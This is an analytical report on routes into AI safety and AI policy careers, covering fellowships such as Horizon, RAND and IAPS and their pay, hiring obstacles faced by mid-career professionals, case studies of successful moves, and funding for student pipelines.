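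The main Horizon Fellowship does not require policy experience, and past fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors. For 2027 Horizon added a senior level, typically for people with at least 12 years of full-time work and extensive leadership experience. Senior fellows will lead projects or advise senior decision-makers. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the terms. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' experience, can go only to think tanks, so anyone who wants a placement in Congress or an agency needs more experience or a PhD.

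The fellowship suits people who already have jobs, but it is slow. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows then train part-time and remotely from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start in the summer. They can keep their old jobs until then, so they avoid the gap in income that career-transition grants cover. But they wait close to a year between applying and starting, even if they have two decades of experience.

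Horizon created a faster route, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, in June 2026. Horizon sends fellows to executive-branch offices as soon as possible and expects them to contribute from the first day. Fellows must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers those who have or have had a clearance. The terms, set out in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), are much more generous than those of the main fellowship. The program is a clear example of fast absorption, which it achieves by selecting people who need little preparation. But the lower of its two tracks is open to people with about two years' relevant experience, well short of mid-career.

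RAND, a large policy research institute, offers research posts. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* describes a fellowship open to people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, usually for six months, with renewals for up to three years. The centre that hosted it has since become part of a broader one on AI, security and technology. *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, a RAND job advertisement, offers one-year terms that can also extend to three years, with pay at three levels of seniority. Outsiders may find RAND harder to enter than Horizon. *AI Policy Resident*, RAND's advertisement for a similar post, requires experience of research or analysis on AI, emerging technology or its governance, which a tax lawyer or a hospital regulator would probably lack.

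The *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, a shorter fellowship run by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offers up to 45 places in Washington, in London or remotely. One of its two tracks is for people in neighbouring lines of work, such as government, operations or grantmaking, who want to use their existing skills to gain AI policy experience quickly. They might run a workshop or help with a policy memo rather than write a research report. The fellowship lasts three months, but more than half of the previous cohort stayed for another four to twelve weeks.

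| Route | Usual experience | Length | Pay, before extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 base salary |
| Horizon fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months, sometimes renewed | $130,000 base salary |
| Horizon senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months, sometimes renewed | $190,000 or more |
| Rapid Response fellow | From 2 to 6 years upwards | Not stated | $170,000 to $200,000 or more |
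| Rapid Response senior fellow | From 10 to 15 years upwards | Not stated | From $250,000 |
| RAND visiting technical posts | Varies by level | 1 year, renewable up to 3 | $115,400 to $246,600 |
| IAPS fellow | Varied | 3 months | $18,000 in total |
| IAPS senior fellow | Senior professionals | 3 months | $24,000 in total |

The IAPS senior stipend works out at $96,000 a year, about half of what a senior Horizon fellow earns, but the fellowship still attracts very senior people. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 fellows, ten of them senior, including a former principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army, a Marine Corps pilot and a British diplomat with ten years in the Foreign Office. Several of the ten already had experience in AI policy. One was leading work with national security partners at the UK AI Security Institute, and another had led UNESCO's work on AI ethics. For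 people like these, the fellowship is a way to move within AI policy or to work more directly on the risks of the most advanced systems. The other 18 fellows included undergraduates and doctoral students.

Several smaller programmes also take experienced people. TechCongress (2026) calls its senior fellowship, which places technologists with members of Congress, its "mid-career pipeline". GovAI's three-month *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open to professionals from adjacent fields as well as beginners. IST, a security think tank, chose 26 mid-career security practitioners for a programme on AI and nuclear weapons. They can apply what they learn in their current jobs, so they don't need to find a new one in AI safety.

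### How much difference a placement makes

The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles after the fellowship. It placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026, when it was training 35 more, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. The 90% is high, but people who win a place in a congressional office were probably heading for policy anyway.

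BlueDot and the grantmakers have not published comparisons with unsuccessful applicants, but one exists for other fellowships. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* summarises a Harvard study of more than 2,000 applicants to four American public service fellowships, which compared fellows with finalists who did not become fellows. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the programme, and were still significantly more likely to hold one up to eight years after starting the fellowship.

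The researchers used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how each group's employment changed over time. This cancels out lasting differences between the groups, such as better degrees among the fellows, but not changes that affected only one group around the time of the fellowship. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) also reports that fellows were not detectably more likely to have a job of any kind, or to be students. The fellowships seem to have moved people into government who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, which is what a recruiter for AI policy wants.

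If Horizon's effect were the same size, about ten of its 35 fellows in 2026 would have a government job the following year because of the programme. Most of the rest would have found similar work without it. This estimate is rough, because the four fellowships were not about AI and Horizon also counts jobs in think tanks. The effect could also be larger for a biologist with no contacts in Washington than for a recent politics graduate, who has other ways in.

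Public data on policy hiring are otherwise thin. Horizon's 90% figure combines people at different career stages, and its new senior level has no alumni yet. IAPS names places where its alumni work, including RAND and the Future of Life Institute, but does not give the share who found such jobs. Fellowship figures also leave out officials who move to an AI team within their own department, which may be how many of the most experienced people enter. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that more than 3,700 people applied to a policy fellowship run by the Federation of American Scientists, but that measures how many people want policy work rather than how many employers would hire.

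### Career services for people already in work

People who aren't ready for a full-time placement can get advice, introductions and money from Horizon's Career Accelerator, a part-time remote programme that began in April 2025. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes the programme's intended participants, including a mid-career professional who needs support for a transition of three to twelve months and a final-year undergraduate looking for a first job.

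The second cohort of the Horizon Institute for Public Service's Career Accelerator had 45 participants, and by early 2026 Horizon had approved 15 grants of up to $100,000 each. Horizon's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* gives a target of 100 to 150 participants a year and more than $1 million in grants. If a third of the participants received a grant, the average would be roughly $20,000 to $30,000. That might cover a few months of a professional's living costs, so most participants will probably have to keep earning while they look for a policy job.

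Other services specialise in mid-career professionals. Successif and High Impact Professionals offer career advice and run programmes for them, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs a four-day accelerator. Consultants for Impact works to supply managers and operations staff. These services' results are hard to compare because career programmes track outcomes in very different ways, as Coefficient Giving found.

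Employers and career advisers have different impressions of how many experienced people are available. Several interviewees in *AI safety is maturing* reported a shortage of senior professionals who knew how organisations outside the field work. This surprised a reader who runs a career bootcamp, which already attracted relatively large numbers of accomplished professionals, many of them interested in AI safety. The reader asked to be put in touch with the employers. One interviewee said that senior people lack connections to organisations that might hire them, rather than knowledge of AI safety, which would explain both accounts. If so, introductions would help more than courses. But the bootcamp's clients may not have the kind of experience employers need, and nobody has compared them closely enough with the people employers are looking for to say.

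### The shortage of generalists

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation argued that generalists were the hardest staff to find in AI safety. They based this on conversations with about 30 senior leaders and on two years of running training programmes. Around 20 research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while about seven programmes for everyone else would take around 300. Research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. A generalist vacancy might attract hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five who met the core requirements.

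The fellowship numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. By the same account, a few hundred people do generalist work and a few thousand do research, so each group had very roughly one fellow in training for every person already employed. The count of qualified applicants is better evidence, though it depends on what "qualified" means. The core requirements included general competence, a strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. An excellent hospital manager would not meet the knowledge requirement. The apparent shortage of managers may therefore be a shortage of managers who already know the field.

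Kairos and Constellation mainly wanted to train junior people. They thought ambitious juniors could become useful quickly, even if AGI was less than three years away, but that these juniors had no equivalent of the courses and fellowships that lead people into research. A university organiser who wanted to run programmes had to hope that somebody would hire them directly. Kairos and Constellation's argument is the best-known one about the generalist shortage, and it supports a new student pipeline at least as much as recruiting from other careers. They made it while announcing a programme for juniors, which gave both organisations a reason to present the problem that way.

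The Generator Residency ran in Berkeley from mid-June to late August 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month, free housing and a project budget. They spent the first weeks refining a proposal and then carried it out with advice from experienced generalists. The project gave them something to show an employer, which managers usually lack.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort of residents, some of whom worked as chiefs of staff. Managers in AI safety typically get no training when they take on the role. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten of them and turned the results into a series of workshops. Bryan Sukidi built a shared directory of people who have applied to the field's programmes and jobs. It could help employers find strong candidates whom other organisations turned down, but experienced outsiders appear in it only after they have applied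 for something.

Two projects were for people who already had careers. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a free three-day workshop in September for mid-career and senior professionals in law, finance, cybersecurity, government and other fields, with introductions to employers and to career-transition grants. Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis planned an eight-day workshop in Washington for 15 early- to mid-career technical safety professionals who were considering policy. The Washington workshop moves people between jobs in AI safety, so it could improve policy work but slightly worsen the shortage of technical staff.

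Kairos and Constellation hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have one at an impactful organisation within 12 months, by August 2027. So far, the residency is evidence that people will do generalist projects if somebody pays and advises them, but not that employers will hire them afterwards.

### What senior operators do

"Operations" covers everything from payroll to deciding what an organisation should do next. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* focuses on senior roles. A chief operating officer helps set strategy and builds the systems to carry it out, including management structures, pay and hiring. A chief of staff takes work off a chief executive, for example by running a hiring round or drafting public statements, and needs to learn how that executive thinks. Recruiting leads decide whom to approach and design candidates' tests. Programme managers create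 and run fellowships, events or publications, while research managers keep research projects on track.

The guide suggests that a top candidate might have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. The field is about to need roughly that experience. At least one AI safety non-profit planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year, and some donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years. Someone who has managed 2,000 people at a bank may be less useful, because another department handled recruitment and IT.

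Growth of this kind also exposes problems that a small team could ignore. One interviewee in *AI safety is maturing* had joined a six-year-old organisation with no written record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to reconstruct them. Another described people with research backgrounds running operations and producing work that others had to correct. The interviewee with the most hiring experience said the best sign in an operations candidate, ahead of commercial management experience or knowledge of AI safety, was previous work at a non-profit, where people deal with legal compliance and with grants that run out.

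### An experienced outsider or a junior insider?

A small organisation often has to choose between a manager who knows little about AI safety and a younger employee who knows the field but has never managed anyone. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers tend to prefer the person who knows the field. Senior staff need to understand the reasons for the organisation's choices because they may have to make some themselves. People who share the mission tend to enjoy the work more and do it better. And busy teams are reluctant to spend time teaching the background. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy.

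The first reason is the strongest. Suppose a chief operating officer has to decide whether to sign a five-year lease. At an ordinary charity, the decision depends on rent and expected growth. If the organisation's leaders think AI could transform the world within three years, it also depends on whether the fifth year matters, and an experienced manager who relies on ordinary instincts could get it wrong. The third reason is weaker, because a junior manager also takes up senior people's time, and for longer.

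How much an outsider needs to know about AI safety beforehand depends largely on how precisely the employer can define the job. An auditor will find an accountant's mistakes whatever the accountant thinks about AI, but an organisation may never find out that its recruiting lead turned away the wrong researchers. The table compares the main roles on this basis, using the judgements of 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, and the employers in the generalist study.

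| Role | Knowledge of AI safety | Likely better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, legal work, HR systems, IT | Can learn on the job | Experienced outsider |
| Relations with government or other institutions | Can probably learn on the job; one outsider did so in weeks | Experienced outsider |
| Policy placement in government | Needs expertise in a relevant technology; training covers how government works | Experienced specialist |
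| Programme manager | Usually essential | Insider, unless the programme is well defined |
| Research manager | Disputed | Depends on how much the role shapes the research |
| Recruiting lead | Essential | Insider, or an outsider who has studied the field |
| Chief of staff | Essential in most cases | Often a junior insider |
| Chief operating officer | Essential, along with experience | Someone with both, who is rare |

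Employers can also mistake a lack of knowledge for a lack of commitment. The generalist study found that few employers have a way to tell the two apart, although some reading can fix a lack of knowledge and a lack of commitment may be permanent. A candidate from local government may care a great deal about AI risk but not know the vocabulary, while someone who has spent two years going to AI safety events can sound committed without being so.

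Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contract work was an underused way to test whether a candidate and an organisation suit each other. A consultant could, for example, redesign an organisation's hiring process over two months while keeping other clients. The organisation would see how quickly the consultant picked up its reasoning, and the consultant would learn whether they liked the work before giving anything up. Contract work particularly suits experienced outsiders because they already have skills they can sell by the day.

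A growing organisation may not have to choose between an experienced operator from outside and a junior insider. If it is going from 40 staff to 80, it can hire the operator and make the insider their deputy, so that each learns from the other what they lack. A team of six can afford only one. It would usually do better with the insider until the founders can no longer make every important decision themselves, and with the outsider after that.

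## What happens to experienced people who try to move?

The fullest account from experienced recruits is a 2026 interview study by the two people who wrote the generalist study. They did 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals who were seriously trying to join the field and seven with heads of organisations and people who match candidates to jobs. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, in areas such as law, government, healthcare and technology. Thirteen people called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made.

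The study doesn't show how common each problem is. Most of the 18 came through the interviewers' first article, which described how hard it was for generalists to get in, and people who were struggling had more reason to respond. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found work from those still looking. One of them, Linnik, is co-launching a project to close the gap the study describes, and so has an interest in the gap being real. The findings are most convincing where applicants and employers described the same problem.

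### What applicants ran into

One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Estimates of the time employers spend on each application ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes. At five minutes each, reviewing all 670 would take about 56 hours, which helps explain why some employers skim.

Candidates who got past that stage could face a very long process. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. This person would have expected less for a higher-level job in another industry. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer wasn't familiar with their earlier submission.

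Nine applicants said they did not know which signals mattered to employers. One, with a decade in product development, had heard that candidates should show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count. Three organisations said they found it hard to interpret credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that were meant to assess values but measured familiarity with the community, for example by asking which events a candidate had attended.

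Few applicants learned why they had failed. Seven interviewees named feedback as one of the field's biggest areas for improvement, because rejected applicants could not tell whether they lacked a skill or had applied at a bad time. *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* offers template letters, updated in September 2026, that direct people towards other opportunities. Sending a template takes almost no effort, but it can't explain an individual decision. Employers miss out on feedback too. One applicant kept criticism of an organisation private because it also acted as a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers.

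Seven of the professionals came to feel that further effort was unsustainable. Five had started building something of their own, and three more were considering it. Some registered organisations or set up consultancies. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* gives a first-person account of about seven months spent mainly on applications, then recommends a similar change of plan, but only to people with a sufficient financial safety net.

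### Four people who got in

Successful moves were often slow too. 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety* profiles Renn, Cameron and Nathan, who came from communications, product management and investment. An urban planning consultant with 30 years' experience published a detailed account of becoming operations director at MATS in June 2025.

| Person | Earlier career | Search | First permanent job in the field |
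|---|---|---|---|
| Renn | Over 10 years, mostly in communications for the UN and Red Cross | 5 to 6 months | Communications lead at SaferAI |
| Cameron | About 10 years in product management for finance | 17 months, about 20 applications | Research manager at MATS |
| Nathan | 5 years managing investment portfolios | Length not stated; a general-interest form led to the job | Head of finance at Goodfire |
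| The planner | 30 years in urban planning and non-profits | About 18 months, about 50 applications | Operations director at MATS |

All four do work that other industries also need, so they could use most of what they already knew. The same is true of Yordanos Asmare, who runs people operations at the research lab FAR.AI after more than a decade at start-ups, non-profits and venture capital firms, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. Cameron tried technical research first, but started applying for different jobs after a project begun on a BlueDot course showed that Cameron's technical skills were rusty.

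Personal contacts helped Renn and the planner a great deal. An adviser at 80,000 Hours introduced Renn to SaferAI's chief of staff, who encouraged her to apply for a vacancy she had missed on the job boards. She had the job within weeks. She thought her earlier contract work for another AI research lab also strengthened her application.

By the end of 2024, the planner had spent about 740 hours on the move, or more than 18 full-time weeks, and had spoken one-to-one with about 140 people. In the first four months of 2025, the planner submitted another 27 applications and completed seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510 in total.

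The main change was in the planner's standing in the field. The planner reported that the core skills they could offer MATS had barely grown in more than two years. But by then they had volunteered for six months as part-time chief operating officer of a small AI safety group, and had three references from the field. If MATS chose well, the employers who rejected the planner earlier may have missed a capable operations director, although some of those jobs may have needed different skills.

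These cases all ended in a job, so they are weak evidence of an average applicant's chances. 80,000 Hours also ended its article by inviting readers to apply for its advice calls. Still, the cases suggest that a good professional may need more than a few months to move. Renn moved that quickly, but Cameron and the planner took about a year and a half.

### What the search costs

Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, described a search that had not yet succeeded. Marais, a freelance web designer, became worried about AI in late 2025 and volunteered for two organisations in the field. Marais interviewed users and redesigned an events page for one, and rebuilt the whole website and set up a database of signatures for the other. Two career advisers had said that the field needed these skills, and people at a conference in London said the same.

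After six months of treating paid work like a side project, Marais had some promising leads but no contract. Many people had advised Marais to write in public as a sign of commitment, but writing takes time that a designer could spend designing. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, also doubted this advice in the comments. He thought candidates should demonstrate success at the work they wanted to be hired for, which usually doesn't involve writing. By that standard, Marais's unpaid work was already good evidence.

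Marais could do this because freelance work still paid the bills. Another reader had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for a high-impact operations job. In the interview study, at least three people had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three others could afford the move but knew people who could not. Only three of the professionals had won a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship, and one person who had successfully moved said the grants were hard to understand from outside.

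Family also changes which jobs a person can consider. Cameron's second daughter was born during the search, and Cameron would not leave London or accept temporary work. That ruled out most fellowships and grants, the routes organisations had created for newcomers. Cameron later thought bolder choices would have had smaller downsides than it seemed at the time, but that is easier to say after finding a permanent job.

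People from outside the English-speaking world face further obstacles. Khvostov argued that mid-career entrants from other countries also have to learn British and American career norms and the field's style of public reasoning. They can work on these alone, but they cannot change visa rules or where in-person work tests are held.

### Why do posts stay empty when hundreds apply?

One of Marais's readers thought organisations should stop saying the field was short of generalists. If demand were so strong, the reader argued, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job. Yet the interview study reports that positions attract hundreds of applications and still stay open for months.

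Counting applications instead of people explains part of the puzzle, since the planner alone submitted about 50. Applicants also concentrate on the best-known employers. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, an 80,000 Hours staff member recalled about 500 applicants for one round of adviser hiring, but expected that many other valuable jobs drew few or none from the effective altruism community. The study does not match applications to individual vacancies, so the employers that receive the most applications may not be the ones with unfilled jobs.

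Senior people may also rely too much on advertised jobs. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025), a field-builder guessed that employers filled 30 to 50% of paid posts without an open hiring round. Conor Barnes, who works on the 80,000 Hours job board, estimated the share at over 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. Both figures are impressions, but Barnes sees a lot of vacancies and has no obvious reason to play down the importance of a job board. If he is roughly right, an experienced person who relies on advertisements competes with hundreds of others for a small minority of the senior jobs.

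Poor fit explains some of the remaining rejections. One recruiter told the interviewers that some applicants could not discuss the experience on their own CVs. One organisation found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. gergo thought many capable professionals failed because they knew too little about the field's organisations, ideas and culture. One had applied to be a chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, failed in the first round and understood why only later, at a conference.

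But another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. Some would presumably have failed later stages, though probably not all 20 every time. When 20 good candidates apply for one job, most will be rejected even if the employer hires well, and a commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* pointed out that some of them eventually give up and take work in other fields. Competition doesn't explain why a job would stay empty for months when the employer has 20 good candidates.

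**Poor selection** is a plausible explanation. The study has eight accounts of experienced candidates meeting interviewers who were still learning how to assess their kind of work. Some of these interviewers relied heavily on questions written by AI. In one case the employer's test measured a different skill from the one the job description emphasised. Rejected applicants have a reason to blame the process, so accounts from the hiring side are stronger evidence, and these describe values questions that favour candidates familiar with the community.

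Some employers may also be relying on stereotypes. A professional with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government staff were too rigid for AI safety, though public health workers often have to act quickly on poor information. Among gergo's readers, Geoffrey Miller had often met prejudice against older people in effective altruism, while Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, had not. But gergo had written that hiring managers would expect older candidates to be harder to persuade, and that this was probably true on average.

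Not every employer tests for the field's vocabulary. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety organisation, said he wanted candidates to have thought seriously about the risks and about how soon advanced AI might arrive, but did not need them to know a phrase like "takeoff speed".

One explanation is caution about a bad hire, which could be reasonable. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for Experienced Professionals*, which introduced the September event, notes that a poor leader can sink an organisation quickly. According to gergo, funders may also treat a dismissal as a warning sign about how an organisation is run.

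Whether an employer should wait to hire depends largely on what happens after a bad hire. Suppose, using invented figures, that the deadline for useful work is 36 months away and that a bad hire contributes nothing. The employer can hire somebody now with a 70% chance of success, or search for six more months and raise the chance to 85%.

| Expected months of good work before the deadline | Hire now | Search six more months |
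|---|---|---|
| A bad hire leaves after six months and a good replacement starts at once | 34.2 | 29.1 |
| A bad hire stays | 25.2 | 25.5 |

If the employer is willing to dismiss people, hiring now is much better. Waiting is better only if a bad hire also does damage worth about 34 months of a good employee's work. A chief executive could do that much harm, but a programme manager or an accountant probably couldn't. If the employer never dismisses anyone, the advantage of hiring now disappears, and even slight damage makes waiting better.

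The field's caution about hiring is probably justified for its most senior posts and excessive for many others, unless its organisations find it unusually hard to dismiss people. A recruitment specialist who had worked in regulated financial services wrote that companies there largely accept that some hires will be bad, manage performance closely, and worry more about leaving a post empty. An eight-month hiring process also fits poorly with short timelines, because it uses up more than a fifth of a three-year deadline.

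Caution can suit each employer and still harm the field, as the Lateral Workshop's organisers argued. The first organisation to hire an outsider takes all the risk. If the hire goes well, every later employer can call that organisation for a reference. Each employer therefore has a reason to let another go first, and if one rejects an outsider for lack of references, the next will probably do the same.

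One interviewee suggested copying part of the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government programme. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment of skills such as writing and analysing a problem. Those who passed could take a two-year paid position at any federal agency that wanted them, during which both sides found out whether the job was a good fit. AI safety has no central employer to run such a scheme, but several organisations could share an assessment for similar jobs. Applicants would then not have to repeat the same tests, but a bad assessment would shut people out of every participating organisation.

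### A separate route for mid-career people

According to a proposal from later in 2026, fellowships, the main way into the field, fail mid-career people because of how they are designed. An established professional has to resign, accept much lower pay and join an unfamiliar programme for three months, with no promise of a job afterwards. Anthropic and Horizon pay their fellows well, but nearly all fellowships end without a guaranteed job.

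The proposal's author wanted organisers to find promising people instead of waiting for them to apply, and suggested three steps:

1. Invite people with outstanding records to a short workshop that makes them want to join the field.
2. Offer a career-transition grant to those who decide to move, partly as a sign that the field wants them.
3. Match them with advisers or a co-founder who know the field well, so that the newcomer can carry out a plan without having to devise the strategy alone.

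Praxis, which Chanden Climaco and a colleague organised during the Generator Residency, was the model for the first step. They looked through competition results and invited 40 of the best debaters of the previous two decades to Berkeley for a weekend in August. The group included 20 national champions, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Guests read material including *AI 2027* in advance, then attended talks and discussions with people from AI companies, funders and research groups. Afterwards the organisers helped those who were interested to apply for jobs and programmes.

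Invitations avoid some of the waste in open hiring, because nobody spends a week on an application that fails. They also reach people who would never have thought of applying. But Praxis tested only part of the proposal. It invited debating champions, who can be identified from public rankings that don't exist for hospital managers or payroll directors. The champions won their titles between 2009 and 2026, so some were probably still students. Winning debates is also weaker evidence of skill in management or operations than ten years in the job. The organisers do not seem to have published how many guests changed careers.

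The Lateral Workshop suited mid-career people better. It asked applicants to already know something about AI safety, for example from a BlueDot course, and its organisers planned to support participants after the weekend. They thought professionals lacked a step between an introductory course and a job. Students can learn the field's ideas and meet people through a university group over several years, but a 45-year-old lawyer who finishes an introductory course has no equivalent.

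### Is a weekend enough, and should entry be hard?

The proposal's author thought a week of reading and a weekend workshop could give an experienced person a reasonable grounding in AI safety. One reader doubted this, except perhaps for operations staff, who could learn the rest on the job. They thought that people could quickly learn a shallow version of the field's competing views, but that most would need help to see the world as someone with a different view does. The reader also worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy.

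BlueDot tried a slightly longer format with *Context Week*, which brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days in late August and early September 2026. They read primary sources, argued for assigned positions and wrote memos about their careers. Arguing for an assigned position is a sensible way to understand a view. But the group included people who already worked in the field, and BlueDot does not seem to have published any results, so it is unclear how much context a newcomer can learn in four days.

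The two sides may also want different things from a workshop. The proposal's workshop was mainly meant to make people want to join, and the author advised organisers to cover many kinds of risk and skip the field's internal disputes. The sceptical reader agreed that a short programme is best used to spark interest. Even if a weekend workshop did that, a future head of strategy could still have months of learning to do.

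The same reader thought some of the obstacles might be useful because they select for commitment. Organisers who invite strangers can't know beforehand which of them share the field's aims. Someone who has read and volunteered for a year has at least shown persistence. The reader accepted that the case for quick recruitment was stronger if AI would soon start improving itself, but thought the field should recognise that recruiting this way might be damaging its community in the long run.

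Hardship is a flawed test of commitment because it affects people so unequally. Six months without pay may be an inconvenience for a single person with savings and impossible for a parent with a mortgage, even if they care equally about AI risk. The reader conceded that family commitments could stop someone however committed they were. Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting a similar move, asked in the comments on Marais whether the system was selecting people who could afford long uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of Alston's mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn an income.

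Marais wondered whether some selection for tolerance of uncertainty was appropriate, since the field depends on a small number of donors. This dependence is a fair reason to warn candidates that their jobs may not last, but they can accept that risk without first working unpaid for six months. The test is also least accurate for mid-career people, who are more likely to have dependants and a salary to lose. Employers would learn more about both commitment and ability from a paid trial of a few weeks, with an option to work evenings or remotely, and more parents could afford to take it.

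## Was effort moved away from students, and should it have been?

Students face fewer of the obstacles that hold back experienced applicants. The student pipeline kept growing between 2023 and 2026, even as several recruiters turned their attention to experienced professionals.

No major funder seems to have published its spending by career stage, so the comparison has to rest on individual programmes:

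| Programme | Mainly for | Earlier | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups working on AI safety | Students | 16 in 2022 | About 70 by late 2024 |
| Pathfinder, which funds and mentors group organisers | Students | 15 organisers a semester | Over 100 in 2026 |
| SPAR, a part-time remote research fellowship | Early-career people | About a fifth of its present size when Kairos took it over | Well over 500 places a round in 2026 |
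| University of Chicago summer research fellowship | Students | $285,000 in 2023 | $380,800 in 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours headhunting | People ready for a job | 98 searches in 2023 | 187 in one quarter of 2026 |
| BlueDot career-transition grants | People free to work on the move full-time | None before 2026 | 84 grants, $5.3 million |
| Arkose calls | Experienced machine-learning researchers | 311 from late 2023 to mid-2025 | Closed in 2025 |
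| Horizon senior fellowship | People with 12 years' experience or more | None | First cohort due in 2027 |

The 2022 count comes from *AI safety university groups*, and Kairos (2026) gave the latest figures for Pathfinder and SPAR. The Chicago amounts come from grant records copied on two Longterm Wiki pages, *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2023)* and *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*.

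None of the student programmes in the table shrank. Most of the routes for experienced people started from almost nothing, so they grew faster in percentage terms, but they remain much smaller.

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy stopped funding the organisers of university AI safety groups directly and handed the job to Kairos, which planned to expand the work, according to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. The change could look like a retreat from students, but by that autumn there were 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, as listed in Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*.

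In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. Longterm Wiki recorded an earlier grant of $886,285 in October 2024. The new commitment averages $25 million a year, about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving's whole capacity-building team gave away in 2025. Students will not get all of it, because Kairos also plans an incubator, more training for generalists and workshops for mid-career people. Even so, the commitment is far larger than the $200,000 shortfall that led Arkose to close a year earlier.

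Some effort moved away from students. In 2025 the student group at Georgia Tech decided to spend less time training new undergraduates, and 80,000 Hours became a less natural place for university groups to send undecided members. Kairos considered a major shift away from students because it feared they would not be ready in time, but it then did the opposite.

### Counting the fellows

The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026 comes from *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, in which Kairos and Constellation argued that generalists were scarcer than researchers. The figure covers 20 programmes and is partly extrapolated from data that end in late 2024. One round of SPAR, whose fellows work part-time, would make up at least a fifth of the total.

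Fellows are not all students either. The ERA research fellowship's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists a former Google software engineer and a journalist with ten years' experience, and its *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists both an Oxford undergraduate and a former machine-learning engineer. Some people are also counted more than once. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship.

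Even with these corrections, fellows far outnumber new jobs. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community*, which relies on McAleese's later count, puts the field in 2025 at 600 technical staff, growing 21% a year, and 500 others, growing 30%. At those rates, the field would add about 280 jobs in a year, or one for every seven to nine fellows. Hiring may have sped up since, departures also create openings, and many fellows still have a degree to finish. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for there to be a shortage of junior researchers.

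### The case for students

There are reasons to recruit students regardless of how many there are. AI safety is a young field with little established knowledge to master, so newcomers can do excellent research. An undergraduate can take a semester off, which is harder for a doctoral student with a thesis to finish or a manager with a notice period and a mortgage. University groups cost little to run, and a group that closes when its organisers graduate is hard to restart. If advanced AI takes longer to arrive than expected, today's students will have decades to become senior researchers, founders and mentors.

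People who held this view in 2025 were arguing against *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, which advised groups to concentrate on graduate students and professors. Organisers from 13 groups had already agreed that graduate students were hard to attract and keep, so the advice was also difficult to follow.

### How soon can a student do useful work?

When Kairos started in 2024, it estimated that its most promising participants would need one to three years to have an impact. By 2026 it had cut the estimate to five to nine months. This is the most important new claim in favour of students, because slow training was the main reason for passing them over. If the new estimate is right, a promising student now takes about as long to have an impact as the fastest experienced recruits, such as Renn, and much less time than Cameron or the urban planner.

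The figure applies only to people Kairos considers the most promising, roughly the top tenth of SPAR and the top 30% of Pathfinder. Kairos may have picked some of them partly because they moved quickly. It has not explained exactly what counts as having an impact, or how long the other participants take.

Two other organisations report similar speeds. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, describes many cases of people, including some university students, becoming useful in less than a year. According to AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* (July 2026), it is "not uncommon" for top students to go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. But Coefficient Giving funds Kairos, and Kairos funds the Seeding Initiative, so the three opinions are not independent.

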